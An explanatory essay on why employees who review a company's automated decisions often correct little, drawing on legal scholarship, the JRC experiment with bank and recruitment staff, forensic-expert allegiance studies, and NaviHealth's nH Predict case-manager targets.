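# Human reviewers inside companies: why their oversight of AI may change little, and what can make it work

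## Why a reviewer who works for the company may change little

In human-in-the-loop review, a person takes part in a decision that a computer system makes or recommends. Examples include a loan officer who looks at a credit score before refusing an applicant and a doctor who confirms a machine's reading of a scan. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the person in the loop as an individual involved in "a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm". They deliberately do not require the person to be effective. They found that legislators regularly put people into automated processes without making sure that those people can do what the law expects of them.

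Human oversight is still a popular safeguard. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for it. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law (the GDPR) does. Fourteen stress that a human keeps discretion. The other seven call for meaningful human involvement, meaning that a decision counts as human only if a person with authority and competence weighed it. Green wrote about governments, but many of these documents also cover companies, and he extends much of his analysis to companies.

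The person who reviews a company's automated decisions is often an embedded reviewer, someone who depends on that company for pay, career and working norms. The worry is that this dependence weakens the review. A company adopts an automated system to cut costs, bring in revenue or save time. Some of the decisions that serve those ends are wrong for the customer, patient or worker affected, so a law or company policy adds a reviewer. The company then chooses the reviewer, writes the training, sets the caseload and pays the salary. Over time the reviewer learns why the company wants the firm-preferred outcome (the result that serves its revenue, costs or schedule, whatever its merits) and comes to accept the reasons. The company and reviewer then have a shared rationale, and a wrong decision that fits it no longer looks like an error to the reviewer. If a decision still looks wrong, objecting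 may harm the reviewer and achieve nothing, so the decision goes out with the reviewer's name on it.

None of these steps is inevitable, and how often each one happens probably differs a good deal between companies.

### Procedure in the company's hands

*Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making* (Waldman, 2019) makes the best-known legal version of the argument. Scholars had proposed many ways to make algorithms accountable, including impact assessments, audit trails, rights to an explanation and humans in the loop. Waldman, a law professor, objected that these are all procedures that companies run themselves, and that managers who put efficiency first "will twist process to serve corporate ends".

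His account of the mechanism drew on the sociologist and legal scholar Lauren Edelman, whose book *Working Law* (2016) describes how American employers responded to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on discrimination at work. The statute was vague about what employers had to do, so compliance staff interpreted it, guided by management concerns such as smooth operations and a low risk of lawsuits. They produced ineffective trainings, toothless policies, checklists and diversity offices without power. As more employers adopted these structures, judges began to treat them as best practice and took their existence as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. Procedures like these, which display obedience to a law without serving its purpose, are called symbolic compliance.

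Waldman expects the same of automated decisions. An impact assessment can become a paper trail to use against people who complain. He also warns that policymakers who have imposed a procedure can declare their job done and stop looking.

Waldman says much less about human reviewers. A human in the loop offers an override, he writes, but the human's power "depends entirely on the way the safeguard is implemented on the ground". This claim is more careful than the one about twisting, and more useful, because it leaves room for a reviewer who does have power. The essay contains no measurements of reviewers. Waldman reasons from employment law and his own research on privacy to a new setting, though he later did fieldwork inside technology companies. Still, the pattern Edelman described is not limited to civil rights. In *Cultures of Compliance*, Langevoort observes that compliance practices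 seem to spread among businesses more through pressure to conform than through hard evidence of what works, and quotes a compliance officer who admitted to not knowing whether the company's own program was effective.

### Four causes of weak review

Several different things can make an embedded reviewer weak, and they call for different remedies.

Hiring and training shape what a reviewer regards as a mistake. A company hires people who fit, teaches them its categories and rewards those who apply them fluently, so nobody has to put pressure on them. Waldman quotes a programmer who told the researchers Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz that "it's not our job to figure out if it's right or not". A reviewer with that outlook can check every file carefully and still approve a decision that an outsider would call unfair. In an experiment with bank and recruitment staff, the European Commission found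 that company interests influenced such judgements.

Pay and career prospects matter once a reviewer has seen a problem and must decide whether to raise it. Crootof and colleagues call the underlying difficulty a goal conflict and give an example from medicine. Many American states require doctors to consult a risk score before they prescribe opioids and other controlled drugs. Appriss, the company behind the score, insisted that it was not meant to replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, so doctors have little real freedom to disagree. The pressure in this case comes from the law, but an employer can create the same conflict with a bonus, a promotion or a numerical goal, such as the 1% target reported at UnitedHealth.

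Owning shares in the company also puts pressure on a reviewer, who loses money when a warning delays a product. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, proposes paying reviewers in cash instead. One commenter suggested paying them nothing until events proved them right, and then giving them a huge prize. Someone replied that this would exclude competent people with no other income, and that their shortage of money would give others power over them.

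Some reviewers notice an error and report it but lack the authority to get it corrected. Crootof and colleagues mention the clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only answer a complaint with "that's all the computer will let me do". A more senior employee may have the right to comment on a decision but lack stop authority, the power to block it without the consent of those who want it. Tech Policy Press' *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron* argues that internal risk teams in general are effective only if they can actually reduce the risks.

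The remaining cause, automation bias, has little to do with employment. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and a shortage of time makes checking harder still. Green gathered the evidence on it. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In some experiments, explaining the algorithm's reasoning, a remedy many regulators favour, led people to trust its recommendations more even when they were wrong. The task itself is part of the problem, because an organisation usually buys an algorithm that predicts better than its staff do and then asks the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

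Green's evidence predates 2022, and much of it concerns risk scores and similar prediction tools. The findings are also mixed. An evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of its errors. Little of the evidence concerns the reviewer's employer. If automation bias were the whole problem, moving the reviewer to an independent body would change nothing, because the reviewer would still have the bias.

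### A worked illustration

Some arithmetic shows why the causes need separating. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose a company makes 1,000 automated decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and an embedded reviewer looks at all of them. In 60 of the 100 wrong cases, the reviewer notices the facts that make the decision wrong. The reviewer counts only 30 of those as errors, because the other 30 fit the rationale the reviewer shares with the company. Objecting is awkward, so the reviewer objects to only 12 of the 30. Half of the objections succeed, so the review corrects 6 wrong decisions and 94 stand.

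The calculation is a product of four rates:

corrected = wrong decisions × share noticed × share counted as errors × share objected to × share of objections that prevail

= 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6

Suppose the company responds to criticism with better screens, more time per case and a course on automation bias, and the reviewer then notices the relevant facts in every wrong case. The result rises from 6 to 10. Suppose instead that the reviewer still notices the relevant facts in only 60% of wrong cases, but the company protects reviewers who object and gives them real authority. If they then object to 90% of the errors they recognise and prevail in 90% of those objections, the result is about 24.

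| Change to the review | Noticed | Counted as errors | Objected to | Prevailed | Corrected, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 6 |
| Perfect detection | 100% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| Protection and authority | 60% | 50% | 90% | 90% | about 24 |
| Protection, authority and no shared rationale | 60% | 100% | 90% | 90% | about 49 |

Because the rates multiply, the lowest one, here the willingness to object, offers the most room for improvement. Shared rationale also limits the total, because a reviewer who regards half of the wrong decisions as correct cannot bring it above 50, however vigilant, courageous or powerful they are.

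The model is crude. It treats the four rates as independent, and they surely are not. A reviewer who is always overruled will stop objecting, and after a while may stop looking. The model also assumes that the reviewer never reverses a correct decision. If the reviewer reversed 1% of the 900 correct ones, that would add 9 errors against the 6 removed, and the company would make fewer errors with no review. Green takes this possibility seriously. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode algorithms that recommended release before trial, and they detained more people as a result. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

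### What a low override rate can hide

Outsiders who want to know whether a review works often ask for the override rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. In the first version of the illustration, this rate is 6 in 1,000, or 0.6%.

Suppose a second company's system makes only 6 wrong decisions in 1,000, and its reviewer finds and corrects every one. Its override rate is also 0.6%, but it leaves no wrong decisions standing, while the first company leaves 94. A low override rate may therefore reflect a good system, as a company might argue, or an ineffective review, as a critic might.

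According to Green, under European and British guidance on the GDPR, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. He disagrees with this approach, arguing that if an algorithm is so poor that people must overrule it regularly, the organisation should improve it or stop using it. A reviewer under pressure to show independence could also override correct decisions to meet a quota.

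Someone could tell the two companies apart by taking a random sample of 200 decisions that the reviewer approved at each company and deciding the cases afresh, without seeing the original result. About 19 of the 200 would be wrong at the first company, and none at the second. Planting cases with known errors among the ordinary ones would serve a similar purpose, and a log of failed objections would include the 6 from the first company's reviewer. But colleagues who share the original reviewer's rationale would miss half of the errors in the sample, for the same reason the reviewer missed them.

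### Intent, tolerance and structure

Critics sometimes say that companies design human review to be ineffective. This claim can mean three things, and evidence that establishes one may not support the others.

When a reviewer changes little, somebody may have wanted the review to fail. Evidence of that intent would have to come from instructions, messages, budgets or testimony, such as testimony that a manager deliberately set the caseload too high for anyone to read the files. A low number of corrections is not enough, because it can also result from incompetence or from an AI system that makes few mistakes.

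A weaker reading is that managers knew the review was failing and let it continue. Evidence for it would include documents that reached them, such as internal audits, complaints, or figures on how often appeals succeeded, as well as what they did next and what a repair would have cost. The documents need to concern the review itself, not just the AI tool. Green describes how the police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. His admission shows that he knew the tool was unreliable, but to show that he also tolerated weak checking, one would need to know what he had learned about the detectives who were supposed to verify its matches.

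On the last reading, the failure is structural and results from who hires the reviewers, how much work they get and what happens to those who object. Nobody plans it, and perhaps nobody notices it. If reviewers with different pay, authority or employers reach different results on similar cases, that is evidence of a structural cause. So is a pattern that survives a complete change of staff. Waldman and Edelman mostly describe this kind of process. Compliance officers who read a law in management's terms may sincerely believe that they are carrying it out.

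Writers on the subject often deliberately leave the question of intent open. M. C. Elish, whose work Crootof and colleagues use, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Elish writes that a person can end up in this position "accidentally or intentionally". The 2017 collision of the US destroyer *John McCain*, which killed ten sailors, shows how it can happen without intent. A confusing navigation system let helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the system for its other destroyers.

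Crootof and colleagues add that a human in the loop may serve a purpose other than correcting errors. The person may slow a process down, treat the people affected with dignity, preserve a job, or show that somebody did something about the machine. They suspect that many reviewers currently play this last role, but have not counted them. If a company never said what its reviewer was for, it is hard to show that it designed the reviewer to fail.

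### The case for inside reviewers

Employees know things that outsiders do not, such as which data field is unreliable, which exception the software cannot handle and which colleague can fix it quickly. They can also see records that a company would hesitate to show an outsider. Greg Kirczenow, who directs AI model risk management at the Canadian bank RBC, told RBC Borealis that motivating one group of experts to check the work of another is "often the best tool available" for making sure that models work correctly. He runs such a group, so he has an interest in the answer. He is also describing experts who examine a whole model, and they are in a better position than a clerk who reviews a queue of individual cases.

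Inside reviewers can also prevent harm before a system launches. If an engineer drops a harmful rule because a reviewer in the company would object to it, the rule never causes any wrong decisions. In the illustration, if one faulty rule lay behind 40 of the 100 wrong decisions, removing it before launch would help more people than the version of the review with protection and authority. This is a real strength of inside review, but it is hard to assess because no override would appear in any record, and a company can claim such successes whether or not they happened. Design documents and records of changes can sometimes show whether they did. If dropping the rule would reduce revenue, though, the engineer has to convince the same colleagues and managers that a reviewer would have to convince later.

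Green accepts that individual reviewers can improve. In some experiments, people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. But he doubts that such techniques will be enough, and he wants governments to stop relying on individual overseers as the main protection. Under his alternative, institutional oversight, an agency must first justify in writing its use of an algorithm for the decision at hand, with evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. It must then publish the justification, which the public must review and approve before the agency may use the algorithm.

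Waldman's argument also applies to written justifications, because they are procedures too. Green guards against this with the second stage, which the agency does not control. Companies have no obvious equivalent, because a private lender or insurer does not answer to voters. Waldman's own proposal is closer to what a company could do. He proposes that independent experts test the code against standards such as non-discrimination. The law would require companies to hire these experts before launch, and regulators would employ their own to run tests afterwards. The experts hired by companies would provide external review, meaning review by a person or body that the company does not employ, but the company they examine would still pay them.

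### Effective challenge

Bank supervisors in the United States faced a version of this problem before the current wave of AI. Banks use statistical models to grant credit and measure risk, and the people best placed to criticise a model often work for the bank that profits from it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, widely known as SR 11-7. It sets a standard called effective challenge, defined as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. Reviewers need incentives to criticise, which are stronger when the reviewers are separate from the developers and when pay and company culture support criticism. They also need technical competence, and they need influence, which comes from explicit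 authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior management.

The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that employees who use a model can give productive feedback and have a strong interest in models that work. But they warned that users are less likely to challenge an outcome that gives them an advantage, and may come to believe that a model carries little risk simply because its results look favourable to the bank. They therefore advised banks to also seek criticism from people independent of the business line that uses the model. This warning, from regulators who are not opposed to banks in general, is close to the idea of a shared rationale.

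The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden on banks. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge, which depends on expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. It still mentions conflicts of interest between reporting lines, but it omits the earlier passage on users who leave favourable outcomes unchallenged and no longer mentions pay. It also states that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour rather than on organisational structure, and that failure to follow the guidance will not by itself bring supervisory criticism.

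The 2011 wording is better for judging in-house reviewers in other industries, because it treats the reviewer's incentives as a separate condition that competence and authority cannot make up for. Neither version settles what a bank should do about the newest systems. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of the 2026 guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", and they expect each bank to determine the controls through its own risk management.

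## The European Commission's experiment with bank and recruitment staff

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals who oversee an AI system stop it from discriminating. European law relies on such oversight, most prominently in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires it for high-risk systems. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reported the study in full. The same team had already published a shorter conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

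The study consisted of a randomised experiment on 1,411 professionals and later interviews with 13 of them. People often cite it without distinguishing between the two. The most important finding for reviewers inside companies, that they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, comes from the interviews.

### The task and the two AI systems

To get applicants whose real performance they could measure, the researchers recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany in February 2023 and gave them two tasks. For the job scenario, each person added up rows of four small numbers for five minutes. For the loan scenario, each person imagined receiving 100 points from a banker and investing them to get 300, then decided how many of the 300 to return. The average applicant completed 61 sums and returned 108 points.

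The team then trained models to predict from an applicant's profile who would be in the top 30%. The fair models used age, education, income and an "interview score" from a short questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. The discriminatory models, which the researchers also call generic, also used gender and nationality, and gave men and Germans higher scores. They were about 91% to 92% accurate, compared with 84.5% for the fair models, although the team kept no separate data for a final test.

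In the summer of 2023, the professionals, who worked in human resources or retail banking in the two countries, each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 saw grades from a fair AI and 477 saw grades from a discriminatory one. The researchers were open about which AI was which. They warned people with the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, showed them a table of its preferences and made clear that they could ignore its grades.

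Recruiters earned 4 points for every sum that a person they had hired solved correctly, minus a wage of 100 points. Bankers earned whatever a chosen borrower paid back. A hundred points were worth €4.30. So the professionals had a small financial incentive to choose well, but no employer set them a target, watched their choices or had any stake in the result.

### How often they followed the advice

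The Commission's own summaries seem to conflict on how often overseers followed AI advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, the researchers' abstract for a conference talk, reports that they followed it in 55% of cases. *Fair decision-making* (2024), a news article from the EU Policy Lab, the Commission unit behind the study, reports that they "largely ignored AI advice".

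Both statements come from the same result in the conference paper. When the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, the widest gap in the experiment, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Someone who never looked at the grades would do so about half the time by chance. People would reach 55% if they followed the AI in one choice out of ten and tossed a coin in the other nine. "Largely ignored" is therefore the better description. "Entirely ignored" would go slightly too far, because a better grade still raised an applicant's chances a little after the researchers controlled for the applicant's characteristics.

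The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. The researchers had predicted, in a plan they registered beforehand, that people would follow the fair AI more. The equal rates are weak evidence about whether the professionals minded discrimination, because they barely used either system.

Ignoring the AI also cost them money. The averages below come from Gaudeul and colleagues.

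| Scenario | AI | Result of the professionals' choices | Result if they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (points repaid) | None | 109.1 | n/a |
| Banking (points repaid) | Fair | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Banking (points repaid) | Discriminatory | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Recruitment (correct sums) | None | 59.1 | n/a |
| Recruitment (correct sums) | Fair | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Recruitment (correct sums) | Discriminatory | 59.9 | 64.8 |

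Without AI, the professionals did no better than if they had picked applicants at random, and having an AI did not improve their results. Following the discriminatory AI was more profitable than following the other one. At the experiment's exchange rate, following it fully would have earned a banker about 43 cents more and a recruiter about 84 cents more, so the incentive was small. Still, profit is the closest measure in this experiment to what a firm would want, and the professionals did not pursue it. The randomised data therefore show no sign that people accepted discrimination because it was profitable.

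The professionals did not show much automation bias either. Gaudeul and colleagues diagnosed the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it would serve them better. The professionals overrode even the AI's strongest recommendations about 45% of the time. They did not single out discriminatory advice to override, so a regulator who saw that rate in a company's records might mistake it for vigorous oversight.

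Asking the professionals would not have helped the regulator find out whether the AI discriminated or who had followed it. Those with the discriminatory AI rated it just as fair and accurate as the other group rated theirs, even though the researchers had told them what it did. Professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than those who said they had not.

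Weak review also appears among people who have no professional habits to defend. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment in which 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted strangers' scores in a maths test with the help of recommendations. Those who could adjust a recommendation were less likely to do so when its error was large than when it was small, and when they did adjust one with a large error, they changed it by less. These students served no company, so weak review can arise without an employer. We can't tell from the JRC experiment how much an employer would add to the problem.

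### Gender and nationality

When deciding on their own, the professionals slightly favoured women. In one of the study's regressions, a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over a man with a comparable profile. This is odd, because 51% of the professionals had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants, and only 17% had said gender was irrelevant.

The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and, according to the conference paper, became a preference for men with the discriminatory AI. The paper describes this reversal as a general effect, but the longer report's breakdown shows it among male professionals, with a weaker effect among women. Discrimination against Italian applicants also increased when the discriminatory AI gave the grades. Even people who mostly disregarded the AI shifted somewhat towards its judgments.

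The fair AI reduced bias by nationality less than bias by gender. German professionals who favoured German applicants kept doing so even when the AI advising them ignored nationality. Its grades did not discourage this preference, and they were free to choose either applicant when the grades were close.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested a concern taken from the economist T. A. Khan, that fair AI advice could make a prejudiced person's discrimination more precise. Suppose a recruiter will hire a woman over a man only if she seems at least two points better, and she is really one point better. Working from rough impressions, the recruiter may overrate her by a point and underrate him by a point, and hire her. An accurate, unbiased AI would correct those errors, and the man would get the job. The researchers did not find this effect. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices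 about as much with either AI as without one.

However, the participants' own preferences influenced the choices in all three groups. A company that adds a human reviewer to a fair system also adds that person's prejudices, which an audit of the software alone would miss.

### What the interviewees said about their employers

In the second part of the study, the researchers interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment for an hour each, then held two workshops with seven of them. In the interviews, they gave the volunteers a sample of the task, asked them to think aloud and then showed them how the AI had reached its grades.

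Some interviewees said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. One German banker asked whether the decision should take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, then answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." He shared the bank's rationale, believing that the decision was meant to serve its profit, and was not describing pressure or fear of a manager. An employer's norms can evidently permit dissent as well as discourage it. Another interviewee from the banking sector said her view of a biased recommendation would depend on company policy. She said her employer let staff depart from an AI's suggestion if they had spoken to the customer and could justify their own assessment.

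The finding that professionals put company interests ahead of fairness comes from interviews with 13 people. The randomised experiment could not have tested it, because the researchers never varied what an employer wanted. They also chose not to publish counts from the interviews, so readers can't tell how many of the 13 put the company first. The body of the report attributes this to "some participants" and the abstract to "they", while the EU Policy Lab's press page, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), states more broadly that "professionals often prioritised company interests over fairness". The make-up of the group is also unclear, since one table in the report lists four Germans, all in human resources, and another lists five, all in banking.

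The study's own results are another reason for caution. If professionals could not accurately report how much they had relied on an AI a few minutes earlier, their statements about what they would do at work may also be inaccurate. They might defy an instruction they say they would follow, or do the opposite.

Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless combine the experiment and the interviews in the first of their five main findings, that overseers go along with AI discrimination if it fulfils the norms and objectives of their organisation. In support, they point out that people in the experiment followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. But the experiment did not involve an organisation, so it could not test whether an organisation's norms and objectives weaken review. The interviews suggest that they do, and this is worth testing.

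The interviews raise a problem for Green's proposal to make institutions, rather than individual overseers, the main protection. Gaudeul and colleagues agree that institutional oversight is needed, but warn that it can also fail if the organisation's unwritten rules are biased. Their interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on how past decisions had turned out. The researchers recommend both, and they want organisations to record and review the reasons for each override. A reviewer inside the company would then notice a recruiter who keeps rejecting Italians, but it would take someone from outside to notice a bias that the company shares with the recruiter.

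### Experts who learn which side hired them

To isolate an employer's influence, a researcher would have to give people the same files and vary whom they believe they are working for. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) did this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, the expert witnesses who tell courts how dangerous an offender is.

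Researchers offered experts free training in the PCL-R, a standard checklist for psychopathy, and the Static-99, a standard tool for estimating the risk that a sex offender will reoffend. In return, the experts agreed to score case files for what they thought was a state agency, at $100 a file. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 signed up and 108 came back three weeks later. A retired lawyer spoke to them for about 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. Everyone scored the same offenders. Only four of the 108 guessed that the consultation was fake.

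Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores. On the PCL-R, where 30 is the usual threshold for concern, the average gap was about three points. The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if the two had met in court. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Ordinary variation between scorers should produce a gap of that size and direction in fewer than 3% of pairs.

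The effect sizes reached a *d* of 0.85. This statistic is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread:

d = (average for prosecution − average for defence) ÷ standard deviation

If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.85 means that the average prosecution expert scored an offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did. That was the largest effect in the study. The effects were smaller on the Static-99, which leaves the scorer less room for judgement. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* stresses this difference. Murrie told the association for its press release, *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that some of the experts showed no bias.

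Lawyers normally choose their experts, and may choose people who already lean their way. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that data from real cases can therefore show partiality but not explain it. The Murrie experiment avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the experts to sides. The two sides' experts then diverged in their judgments. The exact cause is less clear because the supposed client and the content of the briefing changed together, while the fee stayed the same. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, a study of a possible remedy, suggests that the causes are a sense of belonging to a team and a kind of tunnel vision that makes experts notice evidence that helps their side.

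The experts didn't notice any of this. When Murrie and Boccaccini later sent them their scores for comparison, they tended to think other experts were the vulnerable ones. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

### Auditors and moral seduction

A theory about accountants describes a similar blindness. Companies in the United States choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, and a series of financial scandals showed the danger of this arrangement. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that most of the auditors involved had not decided to be corrupt. In their account, which they call moral seduction, pressure to see things the client's way built up gradually, and the auditors did not realise how far it had compromised them. The theory explains how an honest person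 could sign a misleading account. It also implies that threats of punishment will do less than one might hope, because people who don't realise they are doing wrong see no reason to change.

Moore and colleagues offered a theory but did not test it with an experiment. Three of them later supplied some of the missing evidence in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010). They found that affiliation with an interested party easily swayed people's judgements, even when those people had clear incentives to be objective. The bias appeared in private judgements as well as public statements. People who were only trying to please their side would presumably have been more accurate in private, so the researchers concluded that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

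*Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* tested the theory on 80 experienced auditors from international firms. Given a hypothetical scenario, they were reluctant to issue the kind of opinion that warns investors, because they feared it would push the client into bankruptcy. The paper describes this reluctance as unintentional. That is hard to establish from a scenario, because an auditor who knowingly protects a client could give the same answers.

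Auditors are a useful case partly because they work for a separate firm, with its own offices and professional rules, and depend on the client only for the fee. If the theory is right, moving a company's AI reviewers to an outside contractor would leave much of the problem in place as long as the company could choose the contractor and decline to renew the contract.

### From expert witnesses to employees who review AI

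Employees, like the forensic experts, can probably adopt their side's view of a case without noticing, and without a threat, a bonus or a long career in the organisation. The effect is probably stronger in employees, because their ties are stronger than those formed in a quarter of an hour with a lawyer, though Murrie and Boccaccini did not vary how long the experts spent with their side. Of the four rates in the worked illustration, this lowers the one for the stage where a reviewer decides what counts as an error. Protecting reviewers who object would not fix this, and Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's results suggest that paying reviewers for accuracy might not either.

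The difference between the two instruments suggests that reviewers are more likely to favour their employer when the task calls for judgement. They have much more room to do so when deciding whether a borrower seems reliable than when checking whether a date of birth matches a passport. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* suggests a similar pattern. Unfortunately, companies and legislators tend to want a human for exactly the cases that call for judgement, so a stricter checklist would reduce the bias but also make the reviewer less useful.

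Courtrooms also differ from companies in other ways. A trial has two declared sides, and the lawyer told each expert which one they were on. Few employers describe their customers as opponents, and many bank staff sympathise with the people whose applications they read, which may weaken the effect. But a judge hears from the other side's expert and can see a six-point gap between two scores, while a rejected loan applicant has no second score to compare with the first.

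The forensic experts also formed their opinions from the files, while an AI reviewer usually starts from a recommendation. The JRC professionals mostly disregarded the AI's recommendations, but neither experiment tested whether they would have done so under a manager who wanted them followed. Researchers could test this by giving bank staff the same AI decisions to check, telling a random half that the bank loses money on every reversal, and also paying some of them for accuracy. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat varied who chose and paid the reviewers, but they were checking factories' pollution.

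## UnitedHealth's case managers and the 1% target

NaviHealth manages care for insurers and decides how long they should keep paying for a patient's nursing home stay. UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, bought it in 2020. According to several people who worked at NaviHealth, managers wanted staff to follow the computer's advice, unlike in the European Commission's experiment, where no manager wanted the bank and recruitment staff to do so.

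Much of the public evidence comes from four stories that Casey Ross and Bob Herman published in 2023 in STAT, a health news site. The stories draw on internal documents and messages and on interviews with current and former employees, most of them anonymous. They appear in full on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. UnitedHealth denies the central claim, that staff used a computer forecast to refuse care. Patients and their families are suing the company over it, and no court has yet decided who is right.

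### From forecast to denial

Medicare is the public health insurance for Americans over 65 and some disabled people. It typically pays for up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay, provided the patient needs skilled care every day. More than 31 million people have chosen Medicare Advantage instead, in which a private insurer receives public money to cover the same services. The insurer may check whether a patient still needs the care, and it saves money when the patient leaves the nursing home.

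There was good reason for such checks, because for decades nursing homes had raised their profits by keeping patients as long as possible, and some had billed Medicare for care that patients did not need. Tom Scully, who had run Medicare under President George W. Bush, founded NaviHealth to address this. The company offered insurers a deal in which it would manage patients' care for the first 60 to 90 days after a hospital stay and share the savings.

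Its main tool is an algorithm called nH Predict. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis and other medical problems, then answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software finds similar patients in a database of six million and estimates how much therapy the patient will need, how long the stay will last and on what date it should end. STAT watched a case manager do this for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, and the software estimated a stay of 17 days.

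An estimate like this reflects when similar people left, which may differ from when they were well enough to leave. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that some people leave a nursing home because they can't pay or have poor insurance. Their early departures shorten the forecasts for later patients. NaviHealth has published no study of how well nH Predict performs.

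The case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, are nurses and therapists who follow the patient, collect the medical records and review whether the stay should continue. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing with sworn statements from managers, a coordinator may approve more days but may not deny them. If the coordinator cannot establish that the patient still qualifies, the case goes to a medical director, who is a physician. Only medical directors can refuse payment. About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays, and another 460 staff handle requests for admission. Some 122 medical directors decide the cases that both groups refer to them.

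According to the same filing, nH Predict helps set when a coordinator reviews a patient's stay, though the coordinator makes the final decision on the schedule. So even by the company's account, the forecast influences when someone considers whether the patient should leave.

In STAT's slightly different account of the division of labour, the case manager only recommends, and the physician makes the final decision on extensions as well as denials.

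A forecast can become part of a physician's reasoning, as it did in the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that she would need 16.6 days of care. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director cited that number in arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". Her insurer was Security Health Plan, a NaviHealth client, and UnitedHealth did not yet own NaviHealth, so her case is not evidence of what UnitedHealth's own reviewers did later.

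### The arithmetic of the target

Confidential documents that STAT obtained show that NaviHealth graded its case managers on how closely their patients' stays matched the forecasts. In 2022 the goal was to stay within 3% of the forecast days. For 2023 the company narrowed it to less than 1%. The measure pools all of a case manager's patients:

variance = (days stayed − days forecast) ÷ days forecast

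In STAT's example, ten patients whose forecast stays total 100 days can stay at most 101 days in total. If one of them needs five days more than forecast, the other nine must leave a combined four days early to keep the group within the limit. Under the 2022 goal, the limit would have been 103 days, and the nine would have had to leave only two days early in total.

Even across a full caseload, the 1% target leaves little room to depart from the forecasts. One case manager told STAT about having 27 patients at once, and 40 in a busy week. If 27 patients each had a 17-day forecast, the total would be 459 days. The target would allow a margin of about four and a half days for the whole group, which one patient with pneumonia could use up.

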